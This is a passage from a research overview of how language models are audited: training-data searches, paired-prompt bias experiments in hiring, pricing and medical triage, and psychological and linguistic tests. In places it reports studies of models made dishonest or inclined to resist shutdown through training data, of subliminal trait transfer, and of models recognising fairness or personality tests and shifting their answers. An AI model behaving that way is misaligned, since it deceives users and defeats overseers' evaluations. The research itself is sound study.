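Cooper helped develop rival measures, but anyone can check his objections against the published code. He accepts that the longest passages, which run to hundreds of words, are real. They are good evidence that the models had seen those books. But the 85 to 90 percent figure is not a sound estimate of how much the models memorized. This matters because people preparing lawsuits had asked Cooper about citing it.

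### Searching private data under supervision

A developer can let outsiders search its data without letting them read it. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes how the nonprofit and EleutherAI, a research group, tried this on a private dataset of more than 200,000 documents. The evaluator received mock data with the same structure as the real data and used it to write and test a search program. EleutherAI then reviewed the program, ran it on the real documents, inspected the results and released only a summary.

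The evaluator searched for documents about three fairly harmless microbes. For the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, 79 percent of the documents returned were relevant (the search's precision), and the search found 79 percent of the relevant documents (its recall). For influenza, precision was 21 percent and recall 57 percent. A keyword search that misses more than 40 percent of the relevant documents is a poor basis for claiming that a topic is absent. The evaluator could have improved the search by reading the documents it missed, but this arrangement prevents that.

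The evaluator also had to trust EleutherAI to run the approved program on the right data. OpenMined acknowledges that outsiders need a way to verify this and lists it as future work.

Courts can compel a developer to give access to training data that it would not share voluntarily. In The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, the newspaper's experts searched training data on computers that OpenAI had set up. In November 2024, the newspaper's lawyers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased some of the search results, apparently by accident. OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the newspaper had requested. Court-ordered access can still leave experts dependent on machines that the developer controls, and confidentiality orders tend to keep their findings from other researchers.

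Inspecting the training data can show that a developer copied a book into it, but not that the model can reproduce the book. The difference may matter in court. Ahmed and colleagues note that in the two US cases decided by the time they wrote, the judges found that training can be fair use and observed that the plaintiffs had not presented compelling evidence of models reproducing their works.

### Predicting behaviour from data

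Reading all of a model's training data might help predict how it would behave, and Dodge and colleagues found some support for this. They put 294,000 questions to a question-answering model built on T5. Each question compared people from two ethnic groups, for instance by asking which of two women was a bad driver. The model tended to favour "Jewish" and to disfavour "Arab". In C4, the dataset used to train T5, 73.2 percent of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7 percent near "Arab".

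The match is consistent with the model having picked up its bias from C4, but doesn't prove it, because the model had also learned from other datasets. To test this, researchers would have to retrain the model on a version of C4 without the gap, keep everything else the same, and see whether the bias shrank. Showing that the hospital leaflet caused the answer about meningitis would require the same kind of experiment, which few outsiders can afford to run on a large model.

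Post-training datasets are small enough to read, but their effects can still surprise the people who make them. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset on business skills that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7. The dataset made the model more dishonest, which was discovered only after release.

To study such cases, Ye and colleagues generated 6,575 datasets of about 150 questions and answers each. Every dataset made a small model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or writing as if it lived in the nineteenth century. Many of the datasets looked like ordinary training material. One, for example, consisted of everyday questions unrelated to distress, but a model trained on it apologised repeatedly when criticised.

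In a test on 64 of the datasets, 21 machine learning researchers read examples and guessed which behaviour each dataset would produce. Any behaviour the dataset produced counted as correct, and the researchers were right in 63 percent of trials. Random guessing would have scored 50 percent, because many datasets produced several of the behaviours. A leading language model scored 86 percent, partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which two-thirds of the datasets produced. If only the intended behaviour counts, the researchers scored 21 percent, the model 57 percent, and random guessing would have scored 12.5 percent.

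The researchers barely beat chance on either count. However, Ye and colleagues had searched for datasets with unexpected effects, so ordinary data may be easier to judge. Some of the effects also failed to reappear when they repeated the training.

In other cases, a reader may notice nothing unusual in the data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning", in which one model passes a trait to another through data that contain no mention of it. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers became fonder of owls. They got similar results with other animals, trees and even harmful tendencies. The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, so an auditor with this dataset would learn more from a record of which model wrote the numbers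 than from reading the numbers.

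## Experiments with paired prompts

An auditor who can't predict a model's behaviour from its training data can still test that behaviour directly with a paired-prompt experiment, similar to Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment. The design is easier to use on a model than on an employer, because an employer would notice the same résumé arriving twice under different names.

### From pairs of answers to an estimate

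Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model screens job applicants differently based on their names. The auditor chooses a decision for the model to make, such as whether to offer an interview, and prepares two versions of each application that differ only in the name. The auditor submits each version in a separate conversation, often several times to average out randomness in the model's answers, and compares the answers within each pair. If the audit covers several attributes or models, the auditor also corrects for the number of tests.

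If a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, the average effect is the mean difference within pairs:

$$\bar{d} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_{i1} - y_{i2})$$

Here $y_{i1}$ and $y_{i2}$ are the answers for the first and second name in pair $i$, and $n$ is the number of pairs.

Take an invented test with 1,000 pairs. In 60 pairs the model accepts only the first name, in 40 it accepts only the second, and in the other 900 it treats both names alike. The average effect is (60 − 40)/1,000, or 2 percentage points in favour of the first name. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain this. It uses only the 100 pairs with different answers, because if the name made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to go either way:

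$$z = \frac{60 - 40}{\sqrt{60 + 40}} = 2$$

Chance alone would produce a value at least this far from zero about 4.6 percent of the time, just under the conventional limit of 5 percent. Some auditors apply a continuity correction, which subtracts 1 from the difference of 20. That gives z = 1.9 and a probability of 5.7 percent, so the same answers are no longer statistically significant, though a result this close to the limit is weak evidence either way.

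Statistical significance also differs from practical importance. If 5,100 of 100,000 pairs favour the first name and 4,900 favour the second, z is again 2, but the effect is only 0.2 percentage points. How much a gap matters depends partly on the share of applicants the model accepts. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "four-fifths" rule flags a selection rate that is less than 80 percent of another group's. If the model accepts 60 percent of applicants with the first name and 58 percent with the second, the ratio is 97 percent. If it accepts 6 and 4 percent, the gap is still 2 points, but the ratio is 67 percent.

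Testing many things at once produces false alarms. An auditor who runs 14 independent tests at the 5 percent significance level has about an even chance of getting at least one significant result when no bias exists. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, which here lowers it to about 0.36 percent.

### The same meaning in two dialects

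Sociolinguists have long used a paired design called the matched-guise technique, in which people listen to recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted it to language models in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024). They paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standardized American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation begins "I am so happy when I wake up". The team put each text into prompts that never mentioned race, such as "A person who says … tends to be", and measured the probability of words like "intelligent" or "lazy" coming next.

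The team tested 12 versions of five models, the newest of which was GPT-4. The words GPT-4 linked most strongly to speakers of African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the team asked openly about African Americans, the top words were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant".

Hofmann and colleagues set up hypothetical trials in which a tweet by the defendant was the only evidence. Overall, the models convicted 68.7 percent of defendants who used African American English and 62.1 percent of those who used standardized English. For defendants guilty of first-degree murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7 percent of those who used African American English and 22.8 percent of those who used standardized English.

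Hofmann and colleagues tested whether a bias against all nonstandard writing, or against dialects in general, could explain the results, and found that neither did so adequately. The trials are very artificial, since courts don't sentence murderers based on a tweet. The results show that the associations can affect a decision, but the percentages don't predict what a legal product would do.

The study also suggests that a developer could easily miss this bias. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, with GPT-3, which it had not. GPT-3.5's explicit statements about African Americans were much more favourable, but its associations with dialect were not clearly different. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

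### Advice about people with different names

Names are a more common cue than dialect because an auditor can swap them without rewriting anything else. In *What's in a Name?* (2024), Salinas, Haim and Nyarko of Stanford Law School asked models for a number, such as an opening offer for a used bicycle, a starting salary or a candidate's chance of winning an election. They combined 42 prompts with 40 names and repeated each combination 100 times, which produced 168,000 responses from GPT-4. They used names because GPT-4 often refused to answer when a prompt stated someone's race.

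They also tested other models on the same prompts. The table gives GPT-4o's average opening offers to a seller, grouped by what the prompt revealed about the item.

| Information in the prompt | Bicycle, Black names | Bicycle, white names | Car, Black names | Car, white names |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | $150 | $181 | $12,559 | $14,830 |
| Make, model and year | $398 | $407 | $12,055 | $12,056 |
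| The same, plus an estimated value | $408 | $405 | $13,333 | $13,396 |

When the prompt gave no other information, a white seller's name added $31 to the suggested offer for a bicycle and about $2,270 to the offer for a car. Including an estimated value in the prompt removed nearly all of the difference. Descriptions without a number reduced it less reliably. For a house, GPT-4 suggested similar offers to Black and white sellers when it had no details. When the prompt described the house and its location, the average offer was $275,710 for Black names and $302,528 for white names. Some of GPT-4's answers assumed that the white seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood.

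Across all the prompts except those about sport, names associated with Black women got the worst results on average. But when the prompt gave no details about an applicant for a software job, GPT-4 proposed a salary of $75,828 for Black names and $74,488 for white ones. The basketball prompts also favoured Black names, as the researchers had expected from common stereotypes.

The assumption about neighbourhoods raises an old objection, that a name signals social class as well as race. Salinas and colleagues accept that their experiment measures the effect of names rather than of race itself. US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentionally treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race, from disparate impact, which occurs when a rule that never mentions race still disadvantages one group without good justification. The researchers regard their results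 as possible evidence of disparate impact, since a seller called Washington gets the lower offer whether the model has responded to race or to class.

That answers the objection for someone who wants to know whether a product treats customers with these names worse, but not for someone trying to find the cause, because names differ in other ways too. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six models fill a blank in a sentence with one of two first names. In 300,000 responses, gender had the largest effect, followed by the age of the name, its popularity and race. An auditor who compares rare Black names with common white ones could therefore mistake an effect of popularity for one of race. The effects also varied greatly with the sentence. Because the models had to pick one name, the task can exaggerate a preference that would hardly matter if they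 could treat both people alike.

### Hiring audits that disagree

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues began with 801 résumés and accompanying video interview transcripts from real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. They asked GPT-3.5 to rate each candidate from 1 to 5.

They first compared the real applicants by race and gender, the kind of comparison that New York City requires for hiring software. Black and Hispanic applicants received the top score more often than white applicants, but white applicants more often scored at least 4. These estimates were imprecise, and the groups may have differed in qualifications, so the comparison couldn't establish bias.

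The team then made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four races and two genders, by changing names, pronouns and similar details. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. Women scored moderately higher than men with the same qualifications, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates generally scored moderately higher than white ones. As a check, the team asked the models to state each candidate's race and gender. In most cases, the answers matched the intended identity more than 90 percent of the time.

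Other experiments had different results. An and colleagues (2025), as described in VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, tested leading models on about 361,000 fictitious résumés and found that they favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. An audit that reported only one average for all Black applicants could miss the disadvantage to Black men.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models, each on 24,024 pairs of applications to real job postings. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, accepted only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white applicants. Nine favoured Black applicants by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, although two of those results were not significant after a Bonferroni correction. For the other four, including GPT-5.4-mini from 2026, the gap was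 too small to distinguish from zero. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, while most of the later models favoured women.

Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training reversed the bias. Gaebler and colleagues also suspect post-training in the journal version of their study, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025). This is plausible, but neither team tested it, and Gao and colleagues have only one model from before the supposed change. Gaebler and colleagues had also found that a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 favoured women and minority candidates. The two teams used different model versions, applications and kinds of answer, so the model's age isn't the only possible explanation.

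All these decisions are also simpler than real hiring. Gao and colleagues gave the model the employer, job title, location and posting date, but no description of the work, and required a one-word answer. As far as Gaebler and colleagues knew, the Texas district did not use algorithms to assess applicants. An employer's software might add its own criteria, compare hundreds of people and leave the final choice to a recruiter.

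Gaebler and colleagues partly answer this objection by using complete applications and varying the task. They reworded the instructions four times, removed the interviews, replaced the district with a mostly white one in West Virginia, and told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidance. The general pattern persisted each time, so it is less likely that one odd prompt produced the result. An employer's own product would still have to be tested to find out how it behaves.

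A model can also pass a test that varies names and still discriminate. If software deletes names before scoring, changing the name will have no effect, but other details may reveal the applicant's race or gender. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues, and found that a simple statistical model could still predict race and gender quite accurately. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a similar finding for nine open-weight models. Researchers with white-box access have also found biases that a model's answers did not reveal.

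### Medical advice for the same symptoms

Clinical audits usually describe the patient directly instead of relying on a name. They use vignettes, short written cases that give the patient's symptoms and background. To test the headache question this way, an auditor would keep the three days of pain and the stiff neck but change whether the patient has a home.

Mahmud Omar and colleagues published a large experiment of this kind in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) from Mount Sinai, where the researchers worked.

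The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. The excess in mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients was roughly six- to sevenfold. The models recommended advanced imaging more often for high-income patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, which summarizes these results, reports that the patterns appeared in all nine models and remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

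Treating patients differently can be medically appropriate. Someone without a home, for example, may have nowhere to rest or nobody to watch for worsening symptoms, which could justify a lower threshold for admission. According to the same summary, however, neither clinical reasoning nor established guidelines supported the differences. It is also hard to tell which group a given difference harms, because an unnecessary invasive procedure carries risk, but missing a necessary one can be worse.

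*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* reports that the direction of bias in three Chinese models depended on the task and the patient's characteristics. Qwen, for example, recommended transferring uninsured patients more often but suggested that women needed less pain medication.

Newer evidence on race is more reassuring. Physicians who tested ChatGPT Health found no clear effect of a patient's race or sex, and a 2026 audit of five recent models found no significant effect of names on emergency triage. But names carry little information about housing, income or sexual orientation, so the triage result doesn't show that the effects of those traits have disappeared.

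### Rating, ranking and wording

The triage result comes from Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, who wanted to know how much the form of a question affects an audit. Lukk had reported that the same models favoured minority applicants for charitable aid when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side.

Vohra and Ravikiran looked for this reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K3 and a Qwen model. The models rated each application from 1 to 5, gave a yes or no, or ranked four candidates.

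None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups stayed significant after correction. When the models rated job applications, those with Black names scored 0.047 points higher than those with white names, about half the effect Lukk had reported. When the models answered yes or no, the acceptance rate was 56 percent and the gap was 0.2 percentage points, which chance could explain. The answers also changed little when the models gave them as function calls, which pass a decision directly to other software.

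Finding no significant difference is informative only if the experiment could have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial gaps to some rankings to test whether their analysis would detect them. It detected large gaps reliably, but not gaps as small as those in dispute. Additional hiring data then ruled out a ranking penalty as large as the largest Lukk had found. The data for lending and triage could not rule it out, so the evidence for equal treatment is weaker in medicine than in hiring.

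Four copies of one application with different names are easy to recognise as a test. The models ranked such copies equally every time, but they did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. When asked in an open question what these requests were for, the models called them fairness or bias tests 89 percent of the time. The equal rankings could reflect evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, or they could reflect that the applications were equally good.

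To hide the comparison, Vohra and Ravikiran mixed applications of different quality and rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at each quality level. The models' responses then identified the request as a fairness test, without being asked, only 2 percent of the time. In these disguised rankings, being listed first raised an application by 0.11 places, an effect at least as large as any effect of race or gender. An auditor who always listed the white applicant first could have mistaken this effect of order for racial bias.

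Rewording the instructions at first seemed to reverse a difference between Black and white applicants because the comparison did not hold everything else fixed. The Black names were on different, weaker applications than the white names. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the apparent effect fell from 0.32 points to 0.01.

Small changes in wording therefore didn't reverse the result in this study or in Gaebler and colleagues' audit. Larger changes can, as GPT-4's advice on house prices shows. The choice of cue also matters. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* reports that Tonneau and colleagues used 14.8 million prompts to compare different ways of signalling the same group, and found that the size and direction of the measured bias depended on the signal. An auditor can address this by choosing several cues and formats in advance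 and publishing all the results. A verdict of "no bias" then applies only to those cues and formats, so a product that ranks applicants by their own writing still needs a separate test.

### Measuring a gap with fewer queries

Running hundreds of thousands of prompts is expensive, and an auditor may have to repeat them whenever a developer updates the model. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) propose a cheaper method, the Bounded Active Fairness Auditor (BAFA). It estimates whether a model is more accurate for one group than for another, using texts for which the auditor already knows the right answers instead of paired prompts.

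The measure is the difference in AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one:

$$\Delta_{\text{AUC}} = \text{AUC}_{\text{group 0}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{group 1}}$$

Suppose a hate-speech filter scores a hateful comment above a harmless one 90 percent of the time when the comments concern one religion, but 76 percent of the time when they concern another, a gap of 14 percentage points.

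BAFA first queries the audited model on a small sample that covers both groups. It then trains two small stand-in models that must both roughly reproduce the scores collected so far. It trains one to make the gap across the whole collection as large as possible and the other to make it as small as possible, which gives an upper and a lower bound. BAFA next queries the texts on which the stand-ins' scores differ most, because those results should narrow the range fastest. It repeats the training and querying until the range is narrow enough for the auditor's purpose, then reports the midpoint.

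In one test, BAFA needed an average of 144 queries to bring the error down to 0.02. Random sampling balanced across groups needed 5,956, about 41 times as many, but Hartmann and colleagues had deliberately made the audited filter very biased. When they tested GPT-4.1-mini on identifying people's occupations from short biographies, BAFA needed 340 queries to reach the same error and balanced sampling needed 1,748. To reach an error of 0.05, BAFA needed 148 and balanced sampling needed 212. BAFA was less accurate than ordinary sampling for roughly the first 100 queries in that test.

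The method also needs more computing in exchange for fewer queries, because it retrains the stand-ins repeatedly. Its bounds are not guaranteed to contain the true gap. They contained it less often for GPT-4.1-mini, which the small stand-ins resemble less. Hartmann and colleagues advise treating the range in such cases as a working estimate.

Even accurate bounds apply only to the chosen measure, the texts tested, and the time of the audit. Hartmann and colleagues warn that a system can meet a fairness criterion and still cause substantial harm that the measure doesn't capture, and that a company could audit only the measures on which it expects to do well.

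## Psychological, linguistic and political tests designed for people

An auditor can count how often a model accepts each group of applicants. Psychologists, linguists and political scientists often want to measure something harder to observe, such as whether a model can work out what another person believes, how much grammar it has learned, or whether it leans to the left. They already have tests of these things for people, and most consist of written questions, so a chatbot can take them too.

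### What changes when a model takes the test

Researchers trust a psychological test because of what they know about the people who take it. They may know the age at which most children start to pass it, or that people who call themselves talkative also tend to enjoy parties. A language model learns very differently from a child, so this evidence doesn't automatically apply to it. A test with good construct validity for people may measure something else in a model.

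Contamination is one reason a test designed for people may not measure the same ability in a language model. The model's training data may include the journal articles that describe the standard tests of social understanding, along with the correct answers and decades of commentary, none of which a four-year-old taking the tests has read.

The position of an answer can also matter more than its content. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner asked a range of models questions from a US Census Bureau survey. The models tended to prefer answers with certain labels, such as "A". After the researchers corrected for order and labels, the answers were close to random. Someone who kept the answers in one order could have taken a preference for the first option as an opinion.

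Adding up the answers to a questionnaire makes sense for people because psychologists have found that their answers are correlated. If a model's answers aren't, the total may not describe anything, even though it looks like a score for shyness or conservatism.

### A bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate"

Theory of mind is the ability to keep track of what other people know, believe and want. Psychologists often test it with false-belief tasks, in which the person taking the test knows something that a character in a story doesn't.

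*Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) tests models on 40 tasks, newly written by an assistant who didn't know the study's hypothesis. In one, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before, reads the label without looking inside. The model then completes one sentence about what Sam sees when she opens the bag (the right word is "popcorn") and another about what she tells a friend she has found ("chocolate"). In another task, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark then moves the cat to a box. The model has to predict that John will look in the basket.

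Davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, solved 90 percent of Kosinski's theory-of-mind tasks before he revised them. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) kept the stories about the popcorn and the cat but altered details that should change the right answer. The table shows the probability that GPT-3.5 gave to the wrong answer.

| Change to the story | Wrong answer | Probability |
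|---|---|---:|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it holds popcorn | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 94% |
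| The cat is on the containers, and John looks around | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks the cat is where John left it | 99% |

Some results also depended on details unrelated to minds. With the transparent bag, the model wrongly completed the sentence about Sam's belief with "chocolate", but it favoured "popcorn" in a sentence about what she loved eating. Ullman had at first reported an error on the second sentence too, but an extra space in his prompt seems to have caused it.

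Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than an average score. Suppose a machine answers 100 questions like 3 × 7 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261. It has probably memorised the small products, so a score of 99 percent for multiplication would be misleading. He also thinks researchers should start by assuming that a model lacks theory of mind, because people readily see minds where there are none.

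Kosinski replied that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks, so his examples couldn't show how often the model failed. He added that a model might fail the transparent versions because it doesn't understand transparency. That could explain the error about the clear plastic bag, but it doesn't explain the errors about Sam's friend or Mark.

Kosinski also made his test harder. The revised version pairs each false-belief story with three in which the character's belief is true, for instance because Sam has looked inside the bag, and adds a reversed version of all four, with popcorn and chocolate swapped. A model solves a task only if it completes all 16 sentences correctly, so a model that always repeats the label fails. The score of davinci-003 fell to 60 percent when Kosinski revised the stories and to 20 percent when he added the controls. GPT-4's score fell only from 95 to 75 percent.

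Ullman was therefore largely right about the model he tested, but his result was a poor predictor of how the next one would perform. Kosinski says GPT-4's 75 percent matches the performance of six-year-olds. That comparison is rough, because studies of children rarely score so strictly. A model that completed 98 percent of the sentences correctly, with its errors scattered at random, would get all 16 sentences right in only about 72 percent of the tasks (0.98¹⁶).

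### People fail some of the alterations too

Ullman assumed that his changes would not trouble anyone with a theory of mind. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, tried similar changes on 757 people. The GPT models did badly again, but the people also failed on half of the changes.

One possible reason is that the altered stories also test knowledge of the physical world. To answer correctly, models and people have to realise that somebody who looks at a glass chest will see the cat inside. Strachan and colleagues say this makes it hard to tell whether they failed to update a character's belief or overlooked a physical fact, such as the transparency of glass.

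In the main part of their study, Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with 250 people on five kinds of test. Because most of the tests were public, they also wrote new items with the same logic. GPT-4 matched or beat people at understanding false beliefs, irony, hints and stories about misdirection. It did worse than people only at recognising a faux pas, where Llama 2, otherwise the weakest model, did better than people.

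In one faux pas story, Jill has just put up new curtains. Her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and hopes that Jill will replace them. Test-takers must say whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the correct answer is no. GPT-4 recognised that Jill would feel hurt, but usually answered that the story didn't give enough information to say what Lisa knew.

Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. GPT-4 might be unable to infer what Lisa knew, it might identify several possibilities without ranking them, or it might infer the right answer but be too cautious to commit to it. When they reworded the question to ask whether Lisa more likely knew or didn't know, GPT-4 answered correctly every time, which favours the third explanation.

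However, the correct answer in these stories is always that the speaker didn't know, so a model that always gives that answer would get a perfect score. The team therefore wrote new stories in three versions, in which the remark suggested that the speaker knew, that the speaker didn't, or neither, and gave them to the models and 900 more people. GPT-4's answers changed with the story in the same direction as people's, although 42 of its 90 answers to the neutral version were unsure, compared with 28 of 303 for people. Llama 2 answered the neutral stories much as it answered those suggesting that the speaker knew. Its earlier success may therefore have come from a tendency to answer that the speaker didn't know.

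A single score would have ranked Llama 2 above both people and GPT-4. The follow-up experiments reversed that conclusion. They could distinguish between the explanations because each predicted different answers. Strachan and colleagues also excluded 13 human participants, some because a language model seemed to have written their answers.

### From stories to games

Later work tests whether models can generally apply their apparent knowledge of minds. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, invented a world in which a character can take fruit from a box beside him or from a basket across the room. He has likes and dislikes, and beliefs about what each container holds. GPT-4o predicted his choice in all 243 combinations. The team compared these predictions with those of simple rule-based models, and the closest match was a model that combined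 beliefs, desires and effort as people do.

The team then turned each combination into a choice between a film starting in 5 minutes and one starting in 90. The logic was the same, so a general theory of how people choose should have produced matching predictions, but the correlation between the two sets was only 0.48. GPT-4o's guesses about what the character believed matched fairly well across the two scenarios (0.78), but its guesses about what he wanted hardly matched (0.18).

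Muchovej and colleagues deliberately did not use human performance as the benchmark, which makes the correlation harder to interpret. A sensible person might walk across a room for a favourite fruit but not wait an extra hour and a half for a favourite kind of film. Given the surprise with Ullman's alterations, it would be useful to know how consistent people are.

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 251 people and several models play games against a computer. In one game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The players took the employee's role for 150 rounds against a program that tried to anticipate their choices. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. In rock-paper-scissors, it adapted to increasingly sophisticated opponents and did better than people.

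Older models improved in the employee game when the researchers made them predict the employer's move before choosing. GPT-4.1's average payoff per round rose from 18.5 to 27.8 points, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 14.2 to 22.4. Sohail and colleagues attribute the improvement to better reasoning about the employer. This is consistent with GPT-4.1's predictions, which were better than chance. But Gemini's were worse than chance, and a DeepSeek model that also improved predicted no better than chance. Groups that changed their choices more often also tended to earn more, so some of the improvement may have come from becoming harder to predict.

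The dispute is therefore no longer mainly about whether models can pass the classic tests. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), which Ullman co-wrote, accepts that they can. It attributes much of the remaining disagreement to confusion about whether a model should match people's answers or the mental processes that produce them. New scores on the same tests won't settle which of these a model should match.

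### Two ways to ask about grammar

Linguists disagree about how to find out what a model has learned. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models* (2023), Dentella, Günther and Leivada asked ChatGPT and two versions of GPT-3 whether sentences were grammatically correct. They used 80 sentences, half of them correct, and asked about each one ten times. The models did better than chance on the correct sentences but worse than chance on the incorrect ones, because they tended to say yes. Their answers also changed between repetitions. The 80 people who took the test were far more accurate and consistent.

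Hu, Mahowald and colleagues reanalysed the same sentences in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024). They compared the probabilities that the models assigned to matched sentences, rather than asking the models for an opinion. By this measure the models were highly accurate and also reproduced some of the finer variation in people's judgments.

The two methods can give opposite results for one model. Take this pair:

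- The key to the cabinets is on the table.
- The key to the cabinets are on the table.

If an auditor asks about each sentence separately and the model answers "yes" both times, it gets one right and one wrong, which is no better than chance.

To use the second method, the auditor feeds in each sentence and reads off the probability of every word given the words before it. The first five words are the same, so they cancel out. Suppose that after "The key to the cabinets", the model gives "is" a probability of 0.20 and "are" a probability of 0.04. The remaining words, "on the table", have a probability of 0.010 after "is" and 0.008 after "are". These figures are invented, but the calculation is the usual one:

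$$\frac{P(\text{sentence with "is"})}{P(\text{sentence with "are"})} = \frac{0.20 \times 0.010}{0.04 \times 0.008} = 6.25$$

The model assigns the correct sentence about six times the probability of the incorrect one, so it passes. It has learned to match the verb to "key" even when "cabinets" comes right before the verb, but it doesn't use this knowledge when asked about grammar. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023), Hu and Levy found this kind of mismatch more generally and warn against concluding from a failed prompt that a model lacks the knowledge.

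Leivada, Günther and Dentella replied that Hu and colleagues had applied an easier standard to models than to people. The people had judged one sentence at a time and had to reject the bad ones, whereas the models only had to assign the better of two sentences a higher probability. The objection has some force because probability also depends on sentence length and how common the words are, so a clumsy sentence about breakfast can be more probable than a perfect one about crystallography. Comparing probabilities therefore only works when someone who knows the grammar has prepared matched pairs.

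Both results can be correct, because probabilities are better evidence of what a model has learned about English, while prompts are better evidence of what happens when a student asks a chatbot to check an essay. For many commercial products, prompts are the only option. Hu and colleagues' method didn't work for ChatGPT, because its interface did not give the probability of a given sentence. OpenAI has since withdrawn the two GPT-3 models, so nobody outside the company can now repeat either analysis on them.

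### Personality questionnaires

Personality tests depend especially on people answering related items consistently. The most widely used kind measures the "Big Five" traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. People rate how well statements such as "I am the life of the party" describe them. Some statements describe the opposite of the trait, so someone who agrees with everything doesn't get an extreme score.

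In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), Sühr, Dorner and colleagues checked whether models' answers have the same structure as people's. Models often agreed both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted. When the researchers prompted models to play many different characters, the answers didn't separate into five traits as people's do. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), however, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues found reliable and valid scores for some larger models trained to follow instructions, though only with particular kinds of prompt.

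Even consistent answers may show only that a model recognises the questionnaire. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues tested this in *Large language models display human-like social desirability biases in Big Five personality surveys* (2024) by varying how many questions a model saw at once, since twenty questions about things like parties are more obviously a personality test than one is. As the number rose, the models described themselves as more extraverted and less neurotic, for example. GPT-4's scores moved by 1.20 human standard deviations, enough to take a person from the median to about the 88th percentile.

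The researchers also looked for simpler explanations. The shift remained when they shuffled or paraphrased the questions. Reversing the statements reduced it but didn't remove it, so a tendency to agree with every statement can't be the whole cause. People also present themselves favourably on such tests, but the same model's personality scores changed substantially with the number of questions it was shown at once, which is an early example of evaluation awareness.

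*The Personality Illusion* (2025), by Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, reports that post-training makes models' self-descriptions in personality questionnaires more stable and more like people's, but that these descriptions don't reliably predict how the models behave in other tasks. Prompting a model to adopt a personality changed its questionnaire answers much more consistently than its behaviour. An auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot is so agreeable that it endorses bad ideas should therefore present it with bad ideas and observe how it responds.

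### Political questionnaires and political answers

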